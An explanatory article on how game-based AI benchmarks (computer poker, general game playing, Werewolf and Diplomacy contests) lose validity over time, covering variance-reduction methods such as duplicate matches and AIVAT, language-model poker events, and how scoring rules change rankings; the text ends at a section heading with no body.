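# How AI benchmarks age: evidence from long-running game competitions

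## Four contest series and what a contest measures

An AI benchmark is a standard task with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems. Games have served as benchmarks since the field began. From the early 2000s, researchers built up long-running contest series around four kinds of play: poker, Werewolf, Diplomacy, and "general game playing", in which a program learns the rules only when the match starts. Early entrants followed hand-written rules. Later ones searched through possible moves or computed strategies meant to avoid losing on average against any opponent. Many of the newest rely on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore hold a conversation or name a move. As entrants change, a benchmark can age, meaning that its score stops being a good measure of their ability.

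In the two-player no-limit event of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, no match among the best three programs ended with a margin above 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*). The big blind is a forced bet that opens every hand, and poker researchers use it as their unit. Lisý and Bowling then wrote an opponent that looked for weaknesses in the second- and third-place programs, and each lost more than three big blinds per hand to it. The winner was not tested in this way because its developers could not take part in time. The two programs' losses were over a hundred times larger than the margins that had decided their places, but the contest's scores did not reflect this weakness.

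A figure like three big blinds per hand is hard to interpret without a baseline, a simple or older system to compare it with. The simplest baseline in poker is to fold every hand. A player who does this loses 0.75 big blinds per hand, the average of the full blind and the half blind that a player pays in turn, so both programs would have lost less to Lisý and Bowling's opponent by always folding. The same baseline helps in judging language models. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) ran the older model GPT-4 against their company's poker program in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. GPT-4 lost about 136 big blinds per hundred hands, while an agent that always folds lost about 65.

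### The four games

Heads-up Texas hold'em is two-player poker. One player must bet a fixed amount called the big blind, the other must bet half as much, and each receives two private cards. Five shared cards are then dealt face up, first three together and then one at a time. The players bet before the first shared cards and again after each deal. A player may fold (give up the hand and the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If neither player folds, the one with the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared cards wins the pot. The game is difficult because each player's private cards are hidden from the other. A bet reveals something about the bettor's hand, and if a player bets only with strong cards, the opponent soon learns to fold.

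In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, so a player has at most three options at any moment. In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any number of chips up to the whole stack, and the competition gave each player a stack of 200 big blinds. Lisý and Bowling report that the two-player limit game has about 10^14 decision points and the competition's no-limit game has more than 10^160.

General game playing tests a program on games that its programmer did not prepare it for. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, describe the goal as systems that learn to play a wide variety of games from the rules alone. The rules are written in a formal logic. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines, and chess takes perhaps several hundred. Past games include checkers on a cylindrical board and tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. According to IEEE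 Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, a program has five or ten minutes to study the new game and then one minute for each move.

Werewolf, also known as Mafia, is a party game of hidden roles that consists almost entirely of talk. *AIWolfDial 2024* (Kano, Sahashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with five players: two villagers, a seer, a werewolf, and a "possessed", who is human but wants the werewolf to win. Each player knows only their own role. By day the players talk and then vote to execute one player. By night the werewolf kills someone, and the seer chooses a player and learns whether they are a human or a werewolf. The villagers' side wins by executing the werewolf, and the werewolf's side wins by reducing the villagers to a minority. Only the seer can check what another player is, but the seer cannot prove being the seer, and the possessed has an incentive to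 claim the same role to spread confusion.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in 1901. They compete for certain provinces, called supply centres, and a player wins by controlling a majority of them. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit may belong to a different player. Players therefore negotiate before each turn, talking privately in pairs and promising one another help. Then they all write down orders, which take effect simultaneously. Meta AI's introduction for newcomers explains that no agreement is binding, so players can double-deal. Diplomacy players call the messages "press". No-press Diplomacy has the same board and orders but no messages, so a program can play it without any command of language.

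### Equilibrium play, in rock-paper-scissors

Poker researchers wanted a notion of good play that does not depend on the opponent, so they borrowed the Nash equilibrium from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each gesture at random a third of the time. Every gesture wins, loses and ties equally often against such an opponent, so neither player can improve by switching to another strategy. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, both players average zero.

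Suppose a player shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response, meaning the strategy with the highest average score against this opponent, is always to show paper. Paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = ¼ point per round. Equilibrium play would have guaranteed the player who favors rock an average of zero. The difference of ¼ point per round is the strategy's exploitability, which is how much more it loses against its best response than equilibrium play would.

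Against an equilibrium player, though, a player who favors rock breaks even, just as a perfect player would, so no number of rounds between them will reveal the fault. Provost and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to distinguish two kinds of mistake: choosing an action that loses value even against a perfect opponent, and choosing sound actions in the wrong proportions. Their benchmark, in which the opponent plays close to equilibrium and does not adapt, detects only the first kind. Rock-paper-scissors has no actions that lose value against a perfect opponent, but poker has many, so playing a near-equilibrium opponent still reveals a good deal about a weak poker player.

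Equilibrium play also has limits. Rubin and Watson (2011) point out in *Computer poker* that such a strategy guards against a worst-case opponent instead of taking advantage of weaker ones, so it may not lose but will win by less than it could. The guarantee also holds only for two players whose gains and losses cancel. Waugh (2014), the poker competition's chair, explained in *2015 three-player Kuhn competition* that with a third player, two opponents who coordinate can take advantage of an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium. The version of Werewolf above has five players, and Diplomacy has seven. Those games have no measure as clear as exploitability is in two-player poker, so anyone measuring skill has to rely on results against particular opponents or on the details of play.

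### Dates, organisers and techniques

The poker series began in 2006 with five teams playing one game, two-player limit hold'em. According to Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, the University of Alberta hosted it and participants had to submit their programs. AAAI, the AI research association whose conference housed the event, announced limit and no-limit play for 2007 and added a multiplayer event in 2008. In 2015 the organisers held no hold'em events, because AAAI had moved its conference forward by six months and few teams could have built a new program in time. Instead, they ran a small contest in three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker. The last edition was in 2018, and *OpenHoldem* (2020) names its champion as Slumbot, written by Eric Jackson, an independent programmer.

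Poker programs in the first decade of research followed expert rules or simulated the rest of the hand many times. By 2016 the three leading entrants in the no-limit event had the same basic structure. Their developers shrank the game by grouping similar hands together and allowing only a few bet sizes. They then approximated an equilibrium of this smaller game with counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that plays against itself repeatedly and shifts towards actions that would have done better. During a match, each program found the situation in the smaller game most similar to the real one and played the strategy computed for it.

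The general game playing contest started a year before the poker one. Its first winners scored positions with rules of thumb that apply to many games, such as the number of legal moves available. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random continuations from the current position and prefers the moves that turn out well on average. Genesereth and Björnsson report that almost every general game player used some version of it by 2013. Their list of champions and one from the University of New South Wales give the same winning program for each year up to 2012, and the university's list continues to 2014. In *Woodstock wins the General Game Playing international competition* (2016), the French laboratory CRIL announced its victory in what proved to be the final edition.

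Kano and colleagues say they have held annual Werewolf competitions under the name AIWolf since 2014. They call the 2024 contest the sixth international one, so that number cannot include every edition. The contest has a protocol division, where programs exchange statements in a simplified artificial language, and a natural-language division in Japanese and English.

Diplomacy has had no comparable annual championship, but a shared format, the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE), has provided continuity. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) dates the format to 2002. DAIDE gives programs a structured syntax for proposing alliances and moves, and Albert (2009), SillyNegoBot (2011) and DipBlue (2015) all used it. In 2022, Meta AI's Cicero used ordinary English instead, and played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league.

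| Series | Years | Organiser | Form of entry | Dominant technique by period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Computer Poker Competition | 2006–2018 (no hold'em in 2015) | University of Alberta at first, later a steering committee | Program submitted to the organisers | 2006: early equilibrium methods beside other approaches; by 2016: equilibrium solvers |
| International General Game Playing Competition | 2005–2016 | Stanford University | Program that answers a central game manager | 2005–2006: general rules of thumb; from 2007: Monte Carlo tree search |
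| AIWolf | 2014 onward, still active in 2024 | AIWolf project, at Japanese universities | Program that connects to the contest server | Protocol division: agents for an artificial language; natural-language division in 2024: mostly language models |
| Diplomacy programs | 2002 onward | No single organiser; DAIDE as shared format | DAIDE agent; Cicero joined a league of human players | 2002–2015: agents with structured messages; 2022: strategic planner with a language model |

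### Five ways a contest can age

A contest is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that differences between them vanish. Two-player limit hold'em is the obvious candidate. A program called Cepheus essentially solved the game in 2015, and that September Waugh (2015), in *Call for Participlation*, passed on the steering committee's view that the limit events "have stagnated and are failing to meet their scientific goals". The message gives no reason. Saturation would explain the committee's view of the two-player game, since a strong entrant in a solved game has little to gain except from weak opponents. But the committee said the same of three-player limit hold'em, which has no solution of that kind, so saturation is probably not the only reason.

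Entrants can also specialise to the format and improve at the contest more than at the game. The 2016 poker winner had to fit within a disk space limit, so its developers used purification, which saves storage by replacing a mixture of actions with a single one. Lisý and Bowling expected this to make the program highly exploitable, because mixing actions keeps a poker player unpredictable, but they had no chance to test it. General game playing guards against narrow preparation because the organisers choose the games and the programs receive the rules only at the start.

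Even if the rules stay fixed, the pool of opponents changes from year to year, and so do scores based on matches against other entrants. *ACPC 2016* (Waugh, 2016) lists Slumbot second in its corrected results. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) gives two rankings for the following year, with Slumbot sixth of thirteen in one and seventh in the other. Slumbot was champion in 2018. Jackson may have revised the program between editions, and its rivals certainly changed, but the finishing places alone cannot separate the two effects.

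Sometimes a new kind of entrant breaks an assumption in the rules. The Werewolf organisers had given each agent five seconds to respond because they wanted a game that physical avatars could one day play aloud in real time. For 2024 they raised the limit to one minute, expecting many teams to use outside services such as ChatGPT, which might take longer to answer. Most of the agents did use language models. Kano and colleagues hope to shorten the limit again, but for now results from 2024 and earlier years come from different tasks, at least where speed matters. Poker had a smaller problem with time limits in its first year. According to *AAAI Computer Poker Championship* (2006), by Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group, the organisers created a special slow event, at one minute per game, to accommodate Carnegie Mellon University's entry. By the time the poker competition closed, its computing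 limits had become a much larger problem.

A benchmark's aging is hardest to notice when its scores still separate winners from losers but no longer track the ability researchers want to measure. Diplomacy attracts researchers because it seems to demand persuasion and deceit. Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents, but Wongkamjan and colleagues found that it won mainly through strategy and much less through what it said.

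The 2016 poker case also belongs here, with a reservation. Lisý and Bowling found weaknesses of similar size in two programs that the University of Alberta had built for the 2013 and 2014 competitions. Programs could therefore rank well without playing soundly at least three years earlier, and this may have been true since the first no-limit event. A score that never measured worst-case play has poor validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability people take it to measure. This design fault becomes ageing when entrants perform about equally on what the score does measure, and most of their remaining shortfall from good play lies in what it doesn't measure. The 2016 margins fit that description, but two earlier programs are weak evidence for a trend.

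### Limits of the evidence

Four series is a small sample, and one of them, the Diplomacy programs, is more a string of separate projects than a contest. The rules of the four series also differ so much that a pattern in one may not appear in the others.

A contest ranks only the programs that teams choose to enter. The poker contest was open to anyone, and AAAI counted 43 programs in 2007, but general game playing drew only 10 to 15 entries a year and the 2024 Werewolf contest had eight teams. In fields this small, the absence of one strong group can change the apparent state of the art. A narrow margin at the top may mean that researchers have little left to learn from the game, or only that the best program did not enter.

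Organisers often competed as well. The University of Alberta hosted the 2006 poker contest, and its program Hyperborean won both tournaments. Martin Zinkevich, who co-wrote the official account, belonged to the winning team. Nolan Bard, another member of that team, chaired the 2010 edition, in which the Computer Poker Research Group (2010) reported winning three first places. As safeguards, AAAI named an outside arbiter for 2010, David Parkes of Harvard, and the contest software was open source. Takeshi Ito helped organise the 2024 Werewolf contest and helped develop one of the agents, and organisers and participants wrote the report together.

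None of this is evidence of unfair play. It matters more for the history, because the people who explain why one technique replaced another are often the people who built it. Genesereth and Björnsson call Monte Carlo tree search the most significant improvement in general game playing, and Björnsson co-wrote CadiaPlayer, which won three titles with it. The list of winners supports their judgement, but it doesn't separate the effect of the search method from the effect of everything else CadiaPlayer's developers did well.

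## Separating skill from luck

A single hand of poker is weak evidence of which player is better, because the better player often holds the worse cards. Averaging over many hands reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. The standard error measures the effect that remains, as the typical distance between a match's average result and the average that endless play would produce. It equals the standard deviation of one hand's result (how widely results vary from hand to hand) divided by the square root of the number of hands, so halving it takes four times as many hands.

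A common rule of thumb is to call one player better when the gap between them is at least two standard errors. If σ is the standard deviation of the result of one hand and g is the average gap per hand, that takes n = (2σ/g)² hands, so halving the gap quadruples the number of hands needed. Noise therefore becomes a bigger problem as a contest matures and its entrants become more evenly matched. By 2016 the leading no-limit programs were similar in design and almost level in their matches. A match length that separates the entrants in a contest's first year can be too short ten years later.

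### Duplicate matches in 2006

The organisers of the first poker contest reduced the effect of luck by dealing the same cards twice, which Littman and Zinkevich call a duplicate match pair. Two programs played a match of 1,000 hands from a fixed sequence of cards. The organisers then reset both programs to clear their memory, swapped the seats and dealt the same sequence again, so each program got the cards its opponent had held. If Hyperborean won a big pot with two aces in the first match, BluffBot held those aces in the second and had the same chance to profit from them.

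Averaging the results of two mirrored matches, in which the programs swap seats and replay the same cards, cancels much of the luck of the deal. If V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of one match result, and r is the correlation between a program's results in the two seats, the average has variance V(1 + r)/2. For unrelated matches, r is zero. With mirrored cards, r is usually negative because a good deal in one seat is a bad deal in the other. An r of −0.5 would halve the variance compared with unrelated matches. The cancellation is never complete, because poker programs choose some actions at random and the two matches soon diverge.

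In the event ranked by total winnings, each pair of programs played 40,000 hands, or 20 duplicate match pairs. The resets made these 20 results independent, so the organisers could estimate the standard error from their spread. Hyperborean beat BluffBot by 0.0514 small bets per hand, with a standard error of 0.0171. (A small bet is the fixed bet of the first two betting rounds and equals the big blind.) The margin was three standard errors, so 40,000 hands were enough to separate the two programs.

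They would not have been enough for a closer match. A standard error of 0.0171 after 40,000 hands implies a standard deviation of 0.0171 × √40,000 = 3.42 small bets per hand. To resolve a gap of 0.01 at two standard errors, the standard error has to fall to 0.005, which takes (3.42/0.005)² hands, or about 470,000. The same calculation for Hyperborean's other matches gives much smaller numbers:

| Match | Margin, small bets per hand | Standard error after 40,000 hands | Hands needed for two standard errors |
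|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean–Monash BPP | 0.7227 | 0.0161 | about 80 |
| Hyperborean–Teddy | 0.4067 | 0.0247 | about 590 |
| Hyperborean–BluffBot | 0.0514 | 0.0171 | about 17,700 |
| Imagined closer match | 0.01 | 0.0171 | about 470,000 |

The first two figures are theoretical, since one duplicate pair already takes 2,000 hands. The organisers could still have found the weakest entrant in an afternoon, and they used almost all of their computing time to make sure about the top two.

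In the other 2006 event, each pair of programs played only 12,000 hands, or six duplicate pairs. Littman and Zinkevich had less confidence in the standard errors from this event, and the published figures support their caution. Hyperborean's margin over Carnegie Mellon's program GS2 had a standard error of 0.0079, while its margin over BluffBot, from the same number of hands, had one of 0.0375. Mirroring the cards may have cancelled more of the luck in one pairing than in the other, but six results per pairing give only a very rough estimate of the standard error.

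### Ties and errors at the top

In the 2006 results of the Annual Computer Poker Competition (ACPC), every winning margin was about three standard errors or more. By 2014, the organisers marked several results among the leading programs as "not separated by a statistically significant margin". In two-player no-limit hold'em, this applied to Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot under one scoring rule, and to Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot under the other. In two-player limit hold'em, it applied to Hyperborean and Feste. For researchers, reporting a tie is more accurate than ranking programs by differences that may be due to chance.

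The 2014 limit results were also corrected after they were first announced, because the chair had set the blinds to the wrong size. A standard error could not have revealed this mistake, because it measures the luck in a match and not whether the match was set up correctly.

A more instructive mistake affected the additional matches that the organisers ran in 2016 to separate the top four no-limit programs. A number called a seed determined all the cards in each match. Waugh said he had generated 64-bit seeds where the dealing software expected 32-bit ones. As a result, all the additional matches used the same sequence of cards. A member of the poker research community noticed the error after the results had been released.

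Waugh wrote that the top agents had in a sense played with an "effective sample size of two", presumably one sequence of cards seen from each of two seats. Repeating a deal averages out the programs' random choices but not the luck of the deal. If the deal contributes variance C and the programs' choices contribute variance P, the average of m repeats has variance C + P/m. Anyone who treated the matches as independent would have divided both terms by m and greatly underestimated the error.

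The organisers played new matches among the top four and then between the top two, and added an error message to the dealing software. The corrected order put Baby Tartanian8, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon, ahead of Slumbot and Tim Reiff's Act1, and Waugh described that order as statistically significant. The contest deserves credit for publishing its log files and correcting its results in public. The episode also shows that a hand count alone is poor evidence of precision, because the number of independent deals matters as much.

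### Subtracting the luck with AIVAT

Duplicate matches work badly with people, who would remember the cards, and they don't remove the luck in the programs' own random choices. An alternative is to estimate how lucky a player was and subtract that from the winnings. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), short for "action-informed value assessment tool", introduced the most effective version of this idea. A recent failure motivated the work. Four professionals had beaten the program Claudico by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100), a huge margin by professional standards, but after 80,000 hands and seven days of play the result was still only on the edge of statistical significance.

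The method starts with the chips a player won and adds a correction for each chance event, such as the dealing of a card. It uses a value function to estimate how good a position is for the player. Each correction is the average estimated value over all the cards that could have been dealt, minus the estimated value after the card that was dealt. A lucky card therefore lowers the corrected score and an unlucky one raises it.

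Suppose the next card is equally likely to help or hurt the player, and the value function rates the player's position at +10 chips after the good card and −10 after the bad one. The average is zero, so the correction is −10 after the good card and +10 after the bad one, which removes most of the card's effect from the score. If the value function were badly wrong and gave +6 and −2, the average would be +2 and the corrections would be −4 and +4, which also cancel over many hands. The corrections would cancel for any pair of values, because the evaluators know the true probability of each card and always subtract the value of the actual outcome from the average of the possible values.

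For this reason the estimate is unbiased, meaning its long-run average equals the player's true average winnings. A poor value function removes less noise but does not favour any player. Burch and colleagues point out that a player therefore cannot get a better score by changing strategy to suit the method.

An earlier technique, MIVAT, made such corrections only for chance events. AIVAT extends them to the player's own decisions. A good poker program might bluff with a certain hand one time in three, and if the evaluators know that probability, they can correct for the luck of whether it bluffed, just as they do for the luck of the cards. They can also average over all the private cards the program might have held, weighted by how likely it was to play each the same way. Because the opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same way, one hand played provides evidence about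 many possible hands.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit hold'em that a program played against itself, with a big blind of two chips. Counting chips gave a standard deviation of 25.96 chips per hand. MIVAT reduced it to 21.29, MIVAT with averaging over private cards to 16.07, and AIVAT to 8.10. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, and (8.10/25.96)² is about 0.097, so AIVAT needs roughly a tenth as many hands as counting chips.

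AIVAT was also tested in Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game in which a player's expected winnings can be calculated. An equilibrium player should win 0.694 chips per game against an opponent that calls or raises at random. After 100,000 games, the chip count gave an estimate of 0.717, and AIVAT, using the equilibrium player's strategy, gave 0.691.

The uncorrected standard deviation of 25.96 chips, or about 13 big blinds per hand, can also be used to estimate the noise in other matches. Over 80,000 hands it gives a standard error of 4.6 bb/100, so Claudico's loss was about two standard errors, consistent with the verdict that it was on the edge of statistical significance. Detecting a gap of 2.4 bb/100, the upper limit on the 2016 leaders' margins, would take about 1.2 million hands by counting chips and about 114,000 with AIVAT. Both estimates are rough because contest players had stacks twice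 as deep as in the test, and duplicate matches would have removed some of the noise.

How much AIVAT reduces the standard deviation depends on the value function. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) repeats the 68 per cent cut and adds that the method did even better in the evaluation of DeepStack, a stronger poker program. The correction can also change which player appears to have won a match. The program Pluribus lost chips overall in a 10,000-hand experiment against professionals, but the AIVAT estimate showed that it was the better player.

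The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that nobody has fitted the value function to the hands under evaluation. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed why this matters by fitting the function to the Pluribus hands they were evaluating. When they chose the function that made the scores vary least, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. When they instead tuned it to the significance test, they could produce a statistically significant win or loss for any player they chose. They advise choosing the value function before seeing the data. They also reduced the number of hands needed by a further 43 per cent by giving less weight to estimates that rest on uncertain values, though this can introduce some bias.

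### Language models at the poker table

Language models have made it more expensive to separate skill from luck. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4 to play 5,000 hands, which took 636 hours. They needed so few hands because they used AIVAT, but the error ranges of their five best models still overlap. AIVAT needs the action probabilities of at least one player, which the researchers' own poker program can supply. Language models normally don't provide these probabilities, so when they play one another, organisers must use mirrored cards or a very large number of hands.

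PokerBattle, a 2025 online event, had little of either. Developer Max Pavlov had nine models play no-limit poker for five days, and tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* counted 3,799 hands in total. The blinds were $10 and $20 in play money, and each model bought in for $2,000 at a time from a $100,000 bankroll. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported profits of $36,691 for OpenAI's o3, $33,641 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 for xAI's Grok.

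The gap between first and second place was $3,050. Two models that go all in against each other with $2,000 each finish the hand $4,000 apart, so a single hand could have made up the difference. The top three won about 48, 44 and 38 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error for one model after 3,799 hands is about 21 bb/100. That standard deviation comes from two-player poker, and players at a full table usually fold more, but even half of it would leave the order of the top three undecided. TechRadar credited o3 with "the steadiest hand" and noted that it had won three of the five biggest pots, which is better evidence that a few hands mattered a great deal than that o3 played steadily.

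PokerBattle does support the coarser conclusion that Meta's Llama 4 played badly, since it lost its entire $100,000 bankroll, far too much to blame on bad cards. The top three models together won almost exactly that amount ($99,128). According to van der Hoeven in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, the other models tried to play as many hands as possible against Llama, so part of the ranking may reflect who got to its chips first. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the hands, considered the sample too small for firm conclusions about poker results but large enough to show patterns in how the models played. That seems right, because each hand contains several decisions, and a habit such as calling too often shows up much sooner than its effect on winnings.

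A smaller event can still yield one clear result if the gap is wide. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 sessions of 20 hands at one table. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips, with a standard deviation of 715 per session. Multiplying by √50 gives a standard error of about 5,060 for the total, so its profit was about three standard errors above zero. Grok 4 came second with 3,705 chips, barely more than one standard error above zero. Opus's lead over Grok 4 is right at the two-standard-error threshold, and the gap between Grok 4 and Qwen3-max, which lost 2,785 chips, is too small to distinguish from luck.

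Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) addressed the luck of the deal more directly. Ten models played 100 games of 100 hands, using ten shuffles with ten random seatings for each. The company found this necessary because the model that finished first in one seating went out early in another. Players kept their chips from hand to hand, so the 10,000 hands amount to 100 results from ten sets of cards. That is enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but the full ranking of 17 models is only approximate. GPT 5.1 finished seven places below its predecessor, GPT 5, and Vals AI described GPT 5.2's first-place finish as a recovery. Chance may account for some of both changes.

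Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform for contests between language models, came closest to the poker competition's old standard. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models each played every other model for 20,000 hands, with 10,000 deals played from both seats. Each model played 180,000 hands, 47 times as many as at PokerBattle, for a total of 900,000 hands across all pairings. Mirrored deals are spreading elsewhere. Softmax plays every hand of its poker contests twice from the same deck, with the table rotated halfway.

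Unlike the old contests, the Game Arena matches had models play in episodes of 100 hands, with access to the full history of the episode and their opponent's cards after every hand, so that they could adapt. Earlier hands can therefore affect later ones, and treating hands as independent would make the results look too precise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead repeatedly drew whole episodes at random and measured how much the averages varied. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also counts each block of 100 hands as one observation.

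| Model | Win rate, bb/100 | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 16.9 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | |

Assuming a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, two models in this table need to be about 9 bb/100 apart for the gap to reach two standard errors. By that measure, GPT-5.2 was the best of the ten and GPT-5 mini the worst, and the six profitable models were better than the four losing ones. Grok 4's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is borderline. The results don't settle the order of o3 and Grok 4, or the order within the group from DeepSeek V3.2 to Grok 4.1 Fast. The error ranges that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated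 from the actual hands support much the same conclusions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished between o3 and Grok at PokerBattle but trailed both by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands here. The larger sample does not support the earlier order, but it does not refute it either, because two-player poker is a different game from poker at a full table.

When Kaggle launched the benchmark in February 2026, it also staged a TV-style knockout among the top eight models, with professional players as commentators (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues treat such brackets as a way to communicate with the public and base their analysis on the full set of matches. They also concede that giving every pair the same 20,000 hands is wasteful, and plan to move hands from lopsided matches to close ones. In 2006, Hyperborean's easiest match needed about 80 hands and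 its hardest more than 17,000, so the savings could be large.

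## Scoring rules and the pool of opponents

More hands make each match result more precise, but organisers still need a rule for turning the results into a ranking. The choice of rule is not obvious when programs beat one another in a circle, as three did in the 2006 bankroll event. Hyperborean beat all three, but BluffBot beat Monash BPP, Monash BPP beat Teddy, and Teddy beat BluffBot. Each margin was more than six standard errors, so luck does not explain the circle and more hands would not have broken it.

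The table gives each program's winnings in small bets per hand. The match results come from Littman and Zinkevich, and the averages come from the Computer Poker Research Group.

| | vs Hyperborean | vs BluffBot | vs Monash BPP | vs Teddy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | | +0.0514 | +0.7227 | +0.4067 | +0.3936 |
| BluffBot | −0.0514 | | +0.5271 | −0.1895 | +0.0954 |
| Monash BPP | −0.7227 | −0.5271 | | +1.1678 | −0.0273 |
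| Teddy | −0.4067 | +0.1895 | −1.1678 | | −0.4617 |

BluffBot came second and Teddy last, more than half a small bet apart. If Monash BPP had not entered, BluffBot's average would exclude its only profitable match and fall to (−0.0514 − 0.1895)/2 = −0.1205. Teddy's would exclude its worst match and rise to (−0.4067 + 0.1895)/2 = −0.1086, narrowly ahead. The new gap of 0.012 is only about a third of its standard error, so the result is best read as a tie. BluffBot's lead therefore came almost entirely from how the two programs did against Monash BPP.

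Adding entrants can change the result even more. If three identical copies of Teddy had entered instead of one, Monash BPP would have averaged +0.45 and won the event, ahead of Hyperborean at +0.40. Monash BPP lost heavily to Hyperborean and BluffBot, but its large winnings against Teddy would have counted three times.

### Total bankroll and instant run-off

The poker competition used two scoring rules for most of its history, total bankroll and instant run-off. Total bankroll, the rule used in the table above, ranks agents by their average winnings against all the other entrants. Instant run-off starts with the same averages, removes the agent with the lowest, recomputes the averages from the matches among the remaining agents, and repeats until one agent is left. Agents rank in the reverse order of their removal. They don't play any new hands, because every round uses the same match results.

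In 2006, a run-off would have eliminated Teddy first and Monash BPP second, giving the same order as total bankroll. The order would have been the same with three copies of Teddy, because the run-off would have eliminated the copies one by one before Monash BPP's winnings from them could affect the result.

The two-player no-limit event of 2008 is the clearest example of the two rules producing different rankings, because the entrants and matches are the same under both. *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* gives the averages for each round. With all four programs in the pool, Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian2-Beta led with 1.378 small bets per hand, followed by BluffBot 3.0 with 1.023 and Hyperborean08 with 0.954. The University of Ballarat's program averaged −3.355 and was eliminated first. Tartanian2-Beta had won 5.371 per hand from Ballarat, more than twice what either rival won, but had lost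 to both rivals. Without Ballarat, its average dropped to −0.618 and it was eliminated next. Hyperborean08 then beat BluffBot by 0.109. The run-off, which was the official rule that year, therefore reversed the order of the top three.

According to Rubin and Watson, the bankroll rule rewards agents that exploit others as much as possible. Bard (2016), in *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, describes the run-off as an attempt to elicit strong equilibrium agents. An agent survives the later rounds by not losing to good opponents, and large winnings from weak ones soon stop counting. Keeping both rules let one contest serve research on both modelling opponents and approximating equilibrium. The names of the 2007 limit events reflected this division. The University of Alberta reported that its Hyperborean07 won "Limit Equilibrium" and its Qeqbot won "Limit Bankroll".

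Teams built their entries to suit the scoring rules. A member of the Alberta group wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the group changed its two-player program for the bankroll events, hoping to take more money from weaker players. Bard compared the group's two no-limit entries for 2013, which shared an equilibrium strategy. Against the same twelve opponents, the bankroll entry won an average of 1,474 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h) and the run-off entry won 472. Yet the bankroll entry lost to five of the twelve by statistically significant margins, while the run-off entry beat them all.

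The winners of the two-player no-limit event show how often the choice of rule mattered:

| Year | Total bankroll | Instant run-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Tartanian4-TBR | HyperboreanNL-IRO |
| 2012 | Little.Rock | Hyperborean |
| 2013 | Slumbot | Hyperborean |
| 2014 | Tartanian7 | Tartanian7 |
| 2016 | Baby Tartanian8 | Baby Tartanian8 |
| 2017 | Intermission | Intermission |

The 2010 results (University of Alberta, 2010) are weaker evidence than those from 2012 because some teams entered a different program under each rule, as the suffixes in the table indicate. Part of the disagreement between the rules may therefore come from differences between the programs. The 2010 limit event also had different winners, PULPO by total bankroll and Rockhopper by run-off. The 2012 no-limit event is a better test because Alberta entered only one program, Hyperborean. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared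 in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Alberta team, reports that Hyperborean did not lose to any opponent and won the run-off. It came second by total bankroll, behind Little.Rock, which had won a lot of chips from the weaker entrants. In that year's limit event, Slumbot won under both rules.

In 2016 an error made the two scoring rules appear to disagree. *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* (Spice, 2016) announced that Baby Tartanian8 had won the total bankroll and finished third in the run-off. The third place came from additional matches that had all repeated the same sequence of cards. After Waugh corrected the error, the program was first under both rules.

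Two scoring rules can also produce the same winner but rank the other programs differently. In Waugh's results for 2017, PokerBot5 came second by total bankroll, less than 3 mBB/h behind Intermission, and the order of the two was only about 65 per cent certain. The run-off ranked PokerBot5 fifth, and it had lost an average of 209 mBB/h to the four programs above it. The bankroll table alone would have made it look about equal to Intermission, which was much safer against strong opponents.

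### The winnings cap

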